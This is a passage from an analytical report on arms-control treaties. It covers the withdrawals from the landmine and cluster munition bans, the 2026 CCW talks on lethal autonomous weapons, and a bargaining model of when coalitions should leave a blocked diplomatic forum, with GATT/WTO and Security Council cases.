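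Neither the supplier nor the recipient had joined the convention, so the transfers did not break it. They do count against the idea that member states can restrain an ally that stayed out. Many of America's closest allies are members, and under Article 21 they had promised to discourage non-members from using the weapons. The United States kept sending the weapons for more than a year, whatever those allies said to it.

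Non-parties have used cluster munitions elsewhere too. Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that researchers for the Cluster Munition Monitor have also heard allegations of Israeli use in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, and of Israeli or American use in Iran in 2026, but could not verify them.

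Russia shows the least sign of restraint. Since February 2022 its forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, some made as recently as 2021. ICBL-CMC says the resulting contamination is evidence of the most widespread mine use in decades. Channels linked to the Russian military posted footage of drones dropping small plastic mines in residential parts of Kherson, and Human Rights Watch verified it. Some residents told its researchers about injuries, and one said some of the mines had arrived in plastic bags, possibly as a disguise.

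This is a serious failure for a theory that relies on stigma. But a treaty that included Russia might not have done better. Russia accepted rules meant to protect civilians from mines as a party to the amended CCW protocol, and those rules have given people in Kherson little protection.

### The treaty or the trend

A treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. The members are likely to be those with the least use for the weapon, and they might have given it up anyway. Opinion was also already moving against landmines before the ban. The United States had stopped exporting them five years before the treaty existed.

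One way around this is to check whether a state's conduct changed when it joined or had already been changing. By that test, the treaty explains only part of American restraint. Another way is to compare members with similar outsiders. The border war between Thailand and Cambodia offers an unusual comparison within a single government. Thailand belongs to the landmine ban and used its procedures to object to Cambodia's alleged mines, but it has not joined the cluster convention and used cluster munitions in the same conflict. This may be because membership matters, or because Thailand joined only the treaty it could obey without much sacrifice.

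These agreements are best tested when members gain a strong reason to break them, because a government shows little commitment by giving up a weapon its army doesn't want. The landmine treaty had few such tests in Europe for 25 years, until Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The first states to leave

Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, was the first state to leave the cluster munition convention. Its exit took effect on 6 March 2025, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". On 1 April Finland's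 prime minister announced that his country would also prepare to leave the landmine treaty. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes in its security.

Parliaments then approved the withdrawals. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The exits took effect after the required six months, on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026 respectively. Finland, Lithuania and Poland indicated that they would start making mines.

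The military case for leaving was less clear than the ministers suggested. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal, and their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not regard the mines as a critical capability. The Latvian and Estonian statements came after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and the Finnish assessment came within months of it. Either the armed forces changed their minds quickly, or the governments wanted to show resolve as much as they wanted the mines.

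The treaty's rule that a party at war cannot leave until the war ends may have encouraged them to leave quickly. Negotiators wrote the rule to keep governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

### How the other members responded

At a meeting in June 2025, at least 22 parties and the African Group expressed concern about five governments' decisions to leave the mine ban treaty. Austria, which had drafted the treaty, regretted the decisions and hoped that the five would still promise never to use, produce or transfer mines. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC also objected, and Lloyd Axworthy, who had started the Ottawa Process, signed an appeal to the five governments to reconsider. Nobody could do much more, because the treaty lets its members leave.

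ICBL-CMC nevertheless found the public reaction from other members "relatively muted". This seems fair, since 22 governments are a small share of the 166 members at the time. Many of the rest were probably reluctant to lecture Russia's neighbours about their defence. The reversal was also abrupt, since in October 2024 Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the ban and encouraging every state to join.

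In a statement from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, argued that Lithuania's exit from the cluster convention had already affected the landmine treaty and warned of a "wider domino effect". The dates are consistent with her view, and the first departure from any treaty probably makes the next one easier. But fear of Russia alone would explain the decisions to leave both treaties. No other state has left the cluster convention since, and Vanuatu joined it in September 2025.

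### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war, so on 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its government argued that it had joined the treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. It argued that Russia's invasion was therefore a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can release a state from a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

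ICBL-CMC, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch, replied that the landmine treaty applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, so Ukraine knew when it joined that the ban would cover every kind of war. It also argued that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not apply in armed conflict. This argument is less certain, because the article it relies on only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The landmine treaty's exit rule is better evidence against suspension. It keeps a state at war bound even after that state gives notice of withdrawal, and it would make little sense for negotiators to require this but let the state suspend the same obligations at once.

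The other parties agreed that Ukraine's suspension of the treaty was invalid. At a meeting in Geneva that Ukraine did not attend, they affirmed in their final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. They also called on Ukraine to "further engage" with them. This made their legal position clear but probably changed little at the front. Ukraine had last reported a stock of nearly 3.4 million mines, which it should have destroyed by 2010, and it also had the American mines.

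### Two readings of the exits

Critics say the withdrawals confirm what Clinton said in 1997. In their view, the ban took mines away from governments that would keep their word and left Russia free to use mines against them. Once the threat from Russia became serious, the members closest to it decided they could not accept that disadvantage. These critics think the treaty was strong only while nobody needed mines, and that its large membership made it look stronger than it was.

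Defenders can point out that the landmine ban has lost only five of its 166 parties. Those five governments went through their parliaments, gave notice and remained bound for another six months instead of secretly restocking, which they would hardly have done if they thought the ban meant nothing. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, and the treaty still has 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Lebanon joined even though its two neighbours, Israel and Syria, are not parties.

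The pattern of withdrawals supports the critics on one important point. Of the six European NATO members that have a land border with Russia, five have left the treaty, and only Norway, which hosted the final negotiations in 1997, has stayed. A ban that the most heavily armed states have not joined can evidently last for decades among governments that do not expect to fight one of them. It is much less secure among governments that do, and the conduct of a single non-party can lead several of them to leave.

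Even so, holding out for Russia's agreement would have forced the negotiators to settle for something like the amended CCW protocol, and more than 55 million mines might still be in storage. Leaving Russia out made those gains possible, but it also meant that the treaty had nothing to offer Russia's neighbours when they decided that keeping their own promises had become dangerous.

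## Why have states not yet taken autonomous weapons out of a blocked forum?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Most members of the CCW want binding rules on these weapons, but Russia and the United States have used the consensus rule to keep them from negotiating any. Governments in much the same position went outside the CCW to ban landmines and cluster munitions. But they have kept discussing autonomous weapons within it for 12 years, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more.

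### From 2014 to the September text

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Fortune (2021) reported that most members asked for a binding agreement at their review conference in December 2021, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were opposed. The conference told its expert group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The following March, Russia refused to adopt the group's agenda, ostensibly because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days and spent the other three in informal closed sessions.

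The group later got a three-year mandate, ending in 2026, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". It had to draft parts of a possible agreement, though members had not decided whether the agreement would be binding. They showed little sign of hurry. At the CCW's annual meeting in 2025, members skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

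Meanwhile, autonomous weapons reached the battlefield. *U.N.-Sponsored Talks on Killer Robots Rules Achieve No Result* (Pearl, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that apparently chose its own targets in Ukraine in the summer of 2026. The drone may have killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that on 25 August the UN and the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions, warning that "the risks have intensified".

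The expert group finished its work on 5 September. Nearly 130 countries agreed on its text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others had several references removed from the text, including those to design and development, ethics, and whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also had the text narrowed from international law as a whole, which includes human rights law, to the laws of war. The deletion of design and development may matter most, because rules that cover only use do not stop a government from building the weapon. The group also left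 the legal form open. The chair of a later meeting praised it for agreeing on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript.

Supporters of a treaty accepted these losses because they wanted an agreed text to negotiate from. By then 76 states had said they were ready to start negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

### Three proposals in October

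The supporters aimed their campaign at the CCW review conference in November. At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiations at the conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute campaigns for limits on AI and co-sponsored the forum.

In mid-October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a fast timetable, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW. The CCW has five, each on a particular kind of weapon, and the newest dates from 2003.

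On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference committee on the subject, circulated a more cautious draft mandate. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol in 2028. He kept what supporters cared about most, negotiations and a binding result, and gave sceptics an extra year.

On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument covering these weapons. The five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Russian and American governments preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines. India did not vote against the resolution,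 although Lex International, a Geneva group quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, named it as a key opponent of negotiations.

The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty. The resolution asked for "an instrument" without saying it should be binding, so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote for it. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the review conference three weeks later, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is still a large majority, and more than the 89 countries that adopted the landmine ban in Oslo.

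### How the mandate shrank in a week

Russia was already holding up CCW business before the conference opened. On 12 and 13 November, annual meetings on two existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas because Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia was mainly concerned with the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to speak at the end of the day, and wanted the chair to stop any observer whom a member accused of being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and even the United States objected.

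On 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda too. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had just urged delegates by video to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Delegates spent the whole week in informal session. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure.

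A clear majority nevertheless backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes what happened to the wording after that. He writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and seems to rely partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings, but press reports give the same result.

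By the evening of Thursday 19 November, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Under a new sentence, the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. During the night the majority gradually gave up on a binding result. The proposal changed from a framework protocol to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to a similar instrument without the presumption. After the last change, two years of talks could end in guidelines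 and still fulfil the mandate.

Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, members would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Delegates in the corridors said its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The talks ended after 4 a.m.

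Under the final mandate, members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Any member can block the text, and even if all agree on it, any member can later refuse to adopt it as a protocol.

Russia made the final objections, but the United States also opposed binding rules. It is hard to know whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text, because Russia's refusal meant that it never had to say. Ebo and Prizeman remark that other delegations can hide behind the one that breaks consensus, which seems to fit the American position.

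### Where Britain, France and Germany stand

A separate treaty would gain a good deal if Britain, France and Germany joined. All three have advanced arms industries and took part in the Oslo Process on cluster munitions.

Britain has been the most reluctant of the three. It opposed binding rules in 2021, and in 2022 it proposed a manual explaining how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. That same year, France, Germany and five other European states proposed in a joint paper to prohibit weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest, which is close to what most treaty supporters want.

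None of the three voted against the First Committee's resolution in October 2026, and Britain and Germany both criticised Russia's conditions on observers. But none of them sponsored the fast timetable. Voters may be more willing than their governments. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty, and the results in France and Germany were similar. But a campaign group commissioned the poll, and people can support a treaty without having a view on whether to negotiate it without the United States.

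### The case for leaving

Human Rights Watch was already urging states in 2022 to take the issue out of the CCW. It argued that the CCW lacked the common purpose, voting, deadlines and broad participation that the group credits for the earlier bans. Russia and India had tried that summer to stop campaigners from commenting on a draft report. The 2026 mandate sets a date of 2028, but members can miss it without consequence. The mandate also keeps the consensus rule, and members still disagree about whether there should be new law.

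Some governments had told Human Rights Watch privately that they feared starting separate talks would look like bad faith, because they had spent years asking the CCW to act. Human Rights Watch replied that work elsewhere would not prevent work in the CCW. It also cited principles that members agreed in 2019, which call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, not the only one. The reply is convincing, because the states that banned cluster munitions kept their CCW seats and used them in 2011 to stop a weaker protocol.

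Delay also helps the governments that are developing the weapons. Every year of talks gives them time to improve their systems, build production lines and write the weapons into military plans, so they would have more to give up under a later ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that the choice of forum matters less than starting, and that willing states should go ahead even if others will not join.

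Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources", but the members accepted one. Beatrice Fihn, who led the Nobel-winning campaign against nuclear weapons, called the result "a failure to act quickly and decisively". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thought the result "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

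Campaigners also described a way to get round the veto without leaving the CCW. As Stop Killer Robots reads Article 8 of the convention, any member can write to the UN Secretary-General to propose a new protocol, and he must ask the other members for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 members), he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. Seventy members had already said they were ready to negotiate, which would be enough. But some of them might not want to force a conference on Russia and the United States, and opponents would probably insist that the conference decide by consensus.

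### The case for staying

The main argument for staying in the CCW is that all the major military powers are members. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere, and India might not either. On this view, such a treaty would bind governments that were unlikely to cause the harm and would not affect the drones used in Ukraine. The argument is more persuasive than it was in 2022, because the withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest that states may leave a treaty if a heavily armed country near them has not joined it.

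Human Rights Watch relies on stigma to influence states that stay outside a treaty. Stigma has a mixed record on mines and cluster munitions, and it may be weaker against autonomous weapons. Investigators can often identify a mine or an unexploded submunition from a photograph. But the difference between a drone that a person steers and one that selects its own target may lie in the software, so an army accused of using the second kind can claim it used the first.

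Some of the states that want negotiations also have their own reasons to hold back. They have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots acknowledges. The campaign presents this as a strength, since a treaty would mean more with such members. But a government that expects to use these weapons has less reason to accept limits that don't bind its rivals. It may prefer to wait for an agreement that includes those rivals, even if that takes a long time.

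Those who favour patience can also point to some movement. The 2021 mandate covered possible measures, the next covered elements of an instrument, and the one for 2027 and 2028 covers the instrument itself. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "step forward on autonomous weapons". A diplomat who attended told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to start work immediately, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

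The optimists are right that the mandate allows a binding result, but they have less reason to be optimistic about the politics. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in November, and nothing in the new mandate gives it a reason to accept a treaty in 2028.

The majority has stayed in the CCW even though it knows how to leave. All seven members of the core group that took cluster munitions out of the CCW were still working inside it in 2026. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand sponsored the fast timetable, and Peru's ambassador drafted the compromise. Norway asked for a strong mandate, and the Holy See submitted a working paper. Four years after declaring that the CCW had run its course, Human Rights Watch called the November conference "a decisive moment" for starting negotiations there.

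The CCW offered states further discussion in 2026, as it had in 2006, so that offer does not explain why they stayed. Norway announced its own conference on the same day as the 2006 offer, but in 2026 no government was ready to host one, probably because a treaty without the main military powers looked less useful for autonomous weapons than it had for cluster munitions.

### After 21 November

No government appears to have announced separate talks in the two weeks after the conference. The clearest call for such talks came before the conference ended. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, said in a radio interview on 14 November that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition bans.

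The full General Assembly votes in December on the resolutions its committees have approved, but adopting the October text would not open talks outside the CCW. The text calls for negotiations there, and the CCW's members have since declined to start them. To move the subject to New York, supporters would need a new resolution convening a conference under the Assembly's voting rules, like the one for the nuclear weapons ban. Some of the 163 governments would probably not vote for that.

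Rauf, speaking in a personal capacity, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to pursue them outside the CCW if it stayed blocked. He expected the choice to depend on what the 2027 and 2028 sessions produced and, if those sessions produced nothing, on whether the majority was willing to go outside the CCW.

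## When is leaving a blocked forum worth it?

Some governments went outside the CCW to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions but have not done so for autonomous weapons. They seem to expect much less this time from a treaty without the main military powers.

### The exit test

A coalition facing a blocker has to compare the agreement it could make elsewhere with the weak deal it could get by staying. Let V be the value to the coalition of the full agreement, with the blocker in it. Let f be the share of that value that survives without the blocker, c the cost of a new forum, and w the value of the weak deal available inside. The coalition should leave if

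f × V − c > w

Suppose V = 10, c = 1 and w = 2. If f is 0.8, leaving yields 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 2 from the weak deal. If f is 0.1, leaving yields 1 − 1 = 0, so the coalition should stay. The break-even point is f = 0.3.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can score a landmine ban exactly, but the test helps show which variable people disagree about. When Clinton said in 1997 that the landmine problem would remain until the producers stopped, he was claiming that f was low. A diplomat who thinks the CCW may still produce a protocol in 2028 is making a claim about w, because the deal available inside the forum includes the chance of a better one later.

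The cost c includes conference halls and interpreters, but also the political capital and reputation that organisers spend without knowing whether enough states will follow, which Faude and Parizek (2020) count in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*. They add a continuing cost, because two forums with conflicting rules make it harder for governments to predict what others will do. In their model, at first, leaving makes the two sides worse off in total, and it makes each side worse off individually unless the old arrangement was extremely lopsided. The model starts from an institution that already works but shares its benefits unevenly, so it fits trade better than landmines, where no ban existed.

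The test also assumes that a coalition gives up the weak deal when it leaves, which is often untrue. The states that banned cluster munitions kept their seats in the CCW. Suppose a coalition doesn't know whether f is 0.8 or 0.1. If it can never return, a failed attempt leaves it with 0 instead of 2, so it should leave only if the chance that f is 0.8 is above two in seven. If it can come back and accept the weak deal, a failed attempt leaves it with 1, which is the weak deal's 2 minus the 1 it spent on the new forum. It should then try if the chance is above one in six.

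### What sets f

A coalition keeps more of the value if it can exclude outsiders from the benefits. The MPIA is the clearest case. The share of the value it keeps, f, is close to 1 for an appeal between two members, whatever the United States does, and 0 for a dispute with the United States. If outsiders benefit anyway, as they do from a cleaner atmosphere, they have little reason to join, and the members pay for benefits that everyone gets.

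Coalitions can sometimes change this through the rules they set. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls. A government could still benefit from a thicker ozone layer without joining, but it would lose part of its trade.

How high f is also depends on whether the blocker's own conduct is the problem. Members of the landmine ban could destroy their own stockpiles and clear their own fields without Russia, so f was fairly high for most of them. For Finland and the Baltic states, f fell sharply once they came to fear a Russian invasion more than they valued other countries' restraint. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have a low f for anyone mainly worried about the drones in Ukraine. The drafters of the nuclear test ban in effect set f to zero, because the treaty cannot take effect while any listed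 state stays out.

The third influence is whether the benefits grow as others join, which can count for or against leaving. A court or a technical standard is worth little to its first few users and much more to its hundredth, and the old forum already has members. Drawing on work by the political scientist Phillip Lipscy, Faude and Parizek expect rival forums to be less attractive where these network effects are strong and newcomers face high barriers.

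But if a new agreement attracts enough members, the same effect works in its favour. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, describes agreements that tip, meaning that each state prefers to wait until membership reaches a certain number and does better by joining after that. Suppose f is 0.1 with 20 members and 0.5 with 60. With V and c as before, a group of 20 gains nothing on net and a group of 60 gains 4. Every government might be glad to belong to the larger group and still refuse to go first. A treaty that takes effect only after a set number of ratifications reduces the risk of going first, since no state is bound until enough others have ratified.

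A major power can also get a new forum past the tipping point by offering money and applying pressure. The landmine coalition managed without the United States, Russia or China, probably because a country gained from clearing its own mines no matter how many others had joined.

### Bargaining with somewhere else to go

A coalition's outside option affects what it can get even if it never leaves. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) sets out a mathematical model of a committee in which only some members have a veto. In every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no member could do better by bargaining differently, the members without a veto get nothing. The paper uses the model to produce figures for the UN Security Council and examines two ways of reducing the veto holders' power: setting a deadline for the negotiations and adding members without a veto. Real diplomacy is rarely this extreme,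 perhaps partly because states can often turn to another body.

Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models a superpower that bargains with other veto-holding states but can also act alone or with an ally. This option helps it reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, because a veto would no longer prevent action. The superpower still usually has to settle for less than it wanted.

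The exit test gives the same result for a coalition. When f is 0.8, the coalition can get 7 by leaving, so it should refuse any deal inside the forum worth less than that. A blocker that would rather help shape the agreement than be left out then has to offer at least 7. When f is 0.1, the coalition would get nothing by leaving, so the blocker can hold it to a deal worth 2. The Arms Trade Treaty's supporters improved their bargaining position by having an outside option, since they could take the treaty to the General Assembly if negotiations were blocked.

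But the blocker has to believe the threat. Voeten finds that doubt about whether the superpower would act can lead it to act even when every state involved would have preferred to avoid that.

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) traces this problem through a wider range of cases. The title refers to using one multilateral institution, old or new, to challenge the rules or practices of another. If the dissatisfied states have no outside option, the old arrangement survives. If they have one, the old institution should normally adapt to keep its authority. It may fail to adapt because its defenders don't believe the threat, or because they believe it but dislike the proposed change more than they fear the rival. The CCW in 2007 looks like the second kind of failure, since its members still could not agree on a text after the cluster munition talks in Oslo and Lima had begun.

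Morse and Keohane use this to describe events and do not claim to predict them. They distinguish creating a competing institution from "regime shifting", Laurence Helfer's term for moving to an existing one. Helfer's work on treaty withdrawal adds that a state may gain more say over a treaty by threatening to leave it. Both ideas apply to weak and strong states, but not equally. Morse and Keohane treat state power as a major influence on whether a coalition has an alternative institution available, and they expect weak states to start with symbolic challenges. In 1976, for example, the UN General Assembly criticised the International Monetary Fund for lending to apartheid South Africa. The Assembly could not stop the loans, but its criticism may have contributed to later restrictions.

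### A threat that changed the Security Council

The Security Council changed one of its consensus rules because a European court made it hard for governments to apply the Council's decisions. A 1999 resolution required UN members to freeze the assets of people on a list that came to cover anyone associated with Al-Qaida or the Taliban. A committee of all the Council's members ran the list by consensus, so a single objection could keep a name on it. In 2002 Sweden asked the committee to remove three Swedish citizens, and three permanent members at first refused. Denmark proposed in 2005 that an ombudsperson hear requests from the people listed, but hardly anyone at the UN expected the Council to agree.

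The critics had no real outside option until Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi on the sanctions list, went to court in Europe. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union (EU) regulation that applied the sanctions to him. More rulings like this could have stopped the EU's 27 member countries from carrying out the UN Security Council's decisions. The Security Council created the ombudsperson in December 2009.

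Kadi won again in a lower European court in 2010, and the following June the Council reversed the consensus rule, so that if the ombudsperson recommended removing a name, the committee needed consensus to keep it. By the time Morse and Keohane wrote, 26 people had left the list through this process and the committee had turned down only three requests.

No government had to leave the Council, but the threat worked only after the court had carried out part of it. An adviser to the court had recommended ruling for Kadi months before the 2008 judgment, yet the Council, with Britain and France among its permanent members, did not respond adequately. Morse and Keohane infer that the Council did not think an adverse ruling was likely enough to act on. They also note that courts face less political pressure than governments, which probably made this threat harder to remove through bargaining than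 one from a coalition of states.

Faude and Parizek explain that talk alone seldom persuades a blocker because a coalition has every reason to say it will leave, whether or not it means it, and complaining takes almost no effort. Creating a rival forum takes much more, so only a determined group will do it, and doing it shows the blocker how serious the group is. Talks can then reopen between two institutions, each with something to offer. On this account, a blocked forum often splits because one side misjudged the other, even though both would have preferred a compromise.

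A coalition may be able to prove its resolve with a much smaller commitment than running a permanent organisation. Norway went some way towards this in 2006 by announcing its own conference, and the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did it by writing their fallback into a resolution. Both steps made retreat embarrassing.

### How the United States and Europe left the old GATT

Powerful states can put pressure on a reluctant majority by leaving a forum, as the United States and the European Community (EC) did when they replaced the GATT with the WTO. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994), they sought new agreements on intellectual property, services and investment that many developing countries did not want.

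The United States and its allies had already changed forums once. Morse and Keohane describe how American companies first sought stronger patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote and developing countries wanted weaker rules for themselves. The United States and its allies then moved the subject to the GATT talks, where they could link it to trade. Developing countries expected those talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods and underestimated how much more the others wanted.

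Under the GATT's rules, an amendment needed two-thirds of the members and bound only those that accepted it. Members also had to give one another their lowest tariffs, a rule called most-favoured-nation treatment. A government could therefore refuse the new agreements and keep its access to American and European markets. Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC PRESSURE TACTICS TO FORCE THIRD WORLD CONFORM*, reported from Geneva that some diplomats from developing countries planned not to sign.

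*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009) describes how the United States and the EC agreed to withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a new one, the GATT 1994, which was the same in substance but legally separate. American negotiators called this plan "the power play". Withdrawing would end their duty to give the old members their best tariffs, and they would owe those tariffs only to countries that accepted the whole WTO package, including the agreements that most developing countries had refused. Any country that held out risked losing guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

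Steinberg dates the decision to 1991. In an earlier passage, which Beder quotes in *Uruguay Round Negotiations*, he says the Americans settled on the plan in 1990 and took it to the EC that October. The earlier date is probably right, because Raghavan was already describing the threat in October 1990. He quoted an EC paper in which withdrawal was to be "used as a leverage" if too few countries accepted the results.

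The round ended with a new treaty instead of an amended GATT (Moore, 1996). In November 1994 the United States was still planning to leave the old agreement as soon as the new one took effect. According to *US TO GIVE NOTICE TO QUIT GATT 1947* (Raghavan, 1994), it was alone in this, since all the others wanted the two treaties to overlap during a transition. The deputy head of the American mission said disputes still pending under the old rules would "all go up in smoke".

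The exit test does not fully capture this move because it leaves out what happens to the states that stay behind. The United States and the EC could not have got patent protection in India or Brazil from a treaty those countries had not joined, so their own f was well below 1. The United States and the EC were in a strong position because any state that stayed in the old GATT would have belonged to a trade agreement without its two main markets.

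States that can do well by themselves may remove an arrangement that others preferred, which the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The other states then join the new arrangement even though they would have preferred no change, so their signatures don't show that they gained. The landmine coalition had no comparable power over the United States, which lost very little by staying out.

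*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) calls consensus in the GATT and WTO "organized hypocrisy". Governments started trade rounds under rules that treated them as equals, but the powerful ones used their bargaining power to conclude them. This description seems too sweeping for consensus in general, since a single member can still block almost anything in the CCW. It fits trade because countries with large markets can withhold access to them.

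### What easy exit does to the forum left behind

Critics of forum shifting worry about the combined effect of having many forums. Faude and Parizek summarise the case made by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who thinks overlapping institutions mostly help powerful states avoid burdensome obligations. In his account, as forums multiply, states no longer have one obvious rule to coordinate around. Violations become harder to monitor, and governments feel less bound by any one set of obligations. Compliance also takes more resources, which most hurts countries with few lawyers and officials.

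Trade negotiations since 1995 partly support the critics. When WTO talks stalled, the United States and the EC turned to agreements with individual countries or small groups. They hoped that the countries left out would feel pressure to accept similar terms, which could later become WTO rules. Steinberg counted about 400 such agreements created since the WTO began and still active in 2009. He thinks having this alternative made both powers less willing to compromise in the WTO.

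The agreements also deprived the United States and the EC of the threat they had used in the Uruguay Round. Each agreement contains its own promise of most-favoured-nation treatment, so a partner would keep its access even if either power left the WTO. Developing countries had also learned from the first use of that threat. They began to bundle their demands so that nobody could buy off members of the group one at a time, and they blocked a range of proposals that the two powers favoured.

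Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude are less worried, arguing that overlapping institutions tend to settle into a division of labour. WIPO's history partly supports this. It struggled to stay relevant after the WTO took over intellectual property, but Morse and Keohane report that it partly recovered its place as a forum for new treaties once the WTO talks had stalled.

The harm from leaving a blocked forum depends on what the forum was still doing. A trade court or a common tariff rule loses value when important members go elsewhere. Leaving the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament would do less harm. A ban on leaving would increase the blocker's power, because the majority could only wait or give in.

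Faude and Parizek take a position between the two camps. They accept that a split does harm at first, but think the two sides can repair the damage by adjusting their rules to each other in small steps. They assume that the sides are about equally powerful and that each still wants what the other can provide. Neither condition holds very well for landmines. Nearly thirty years after the Oslo conference, the amended CCW protocol and the landmine ban still set different rules for the same weapon.

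## Have shared laboratories and technical ventures split over blocked decisions?

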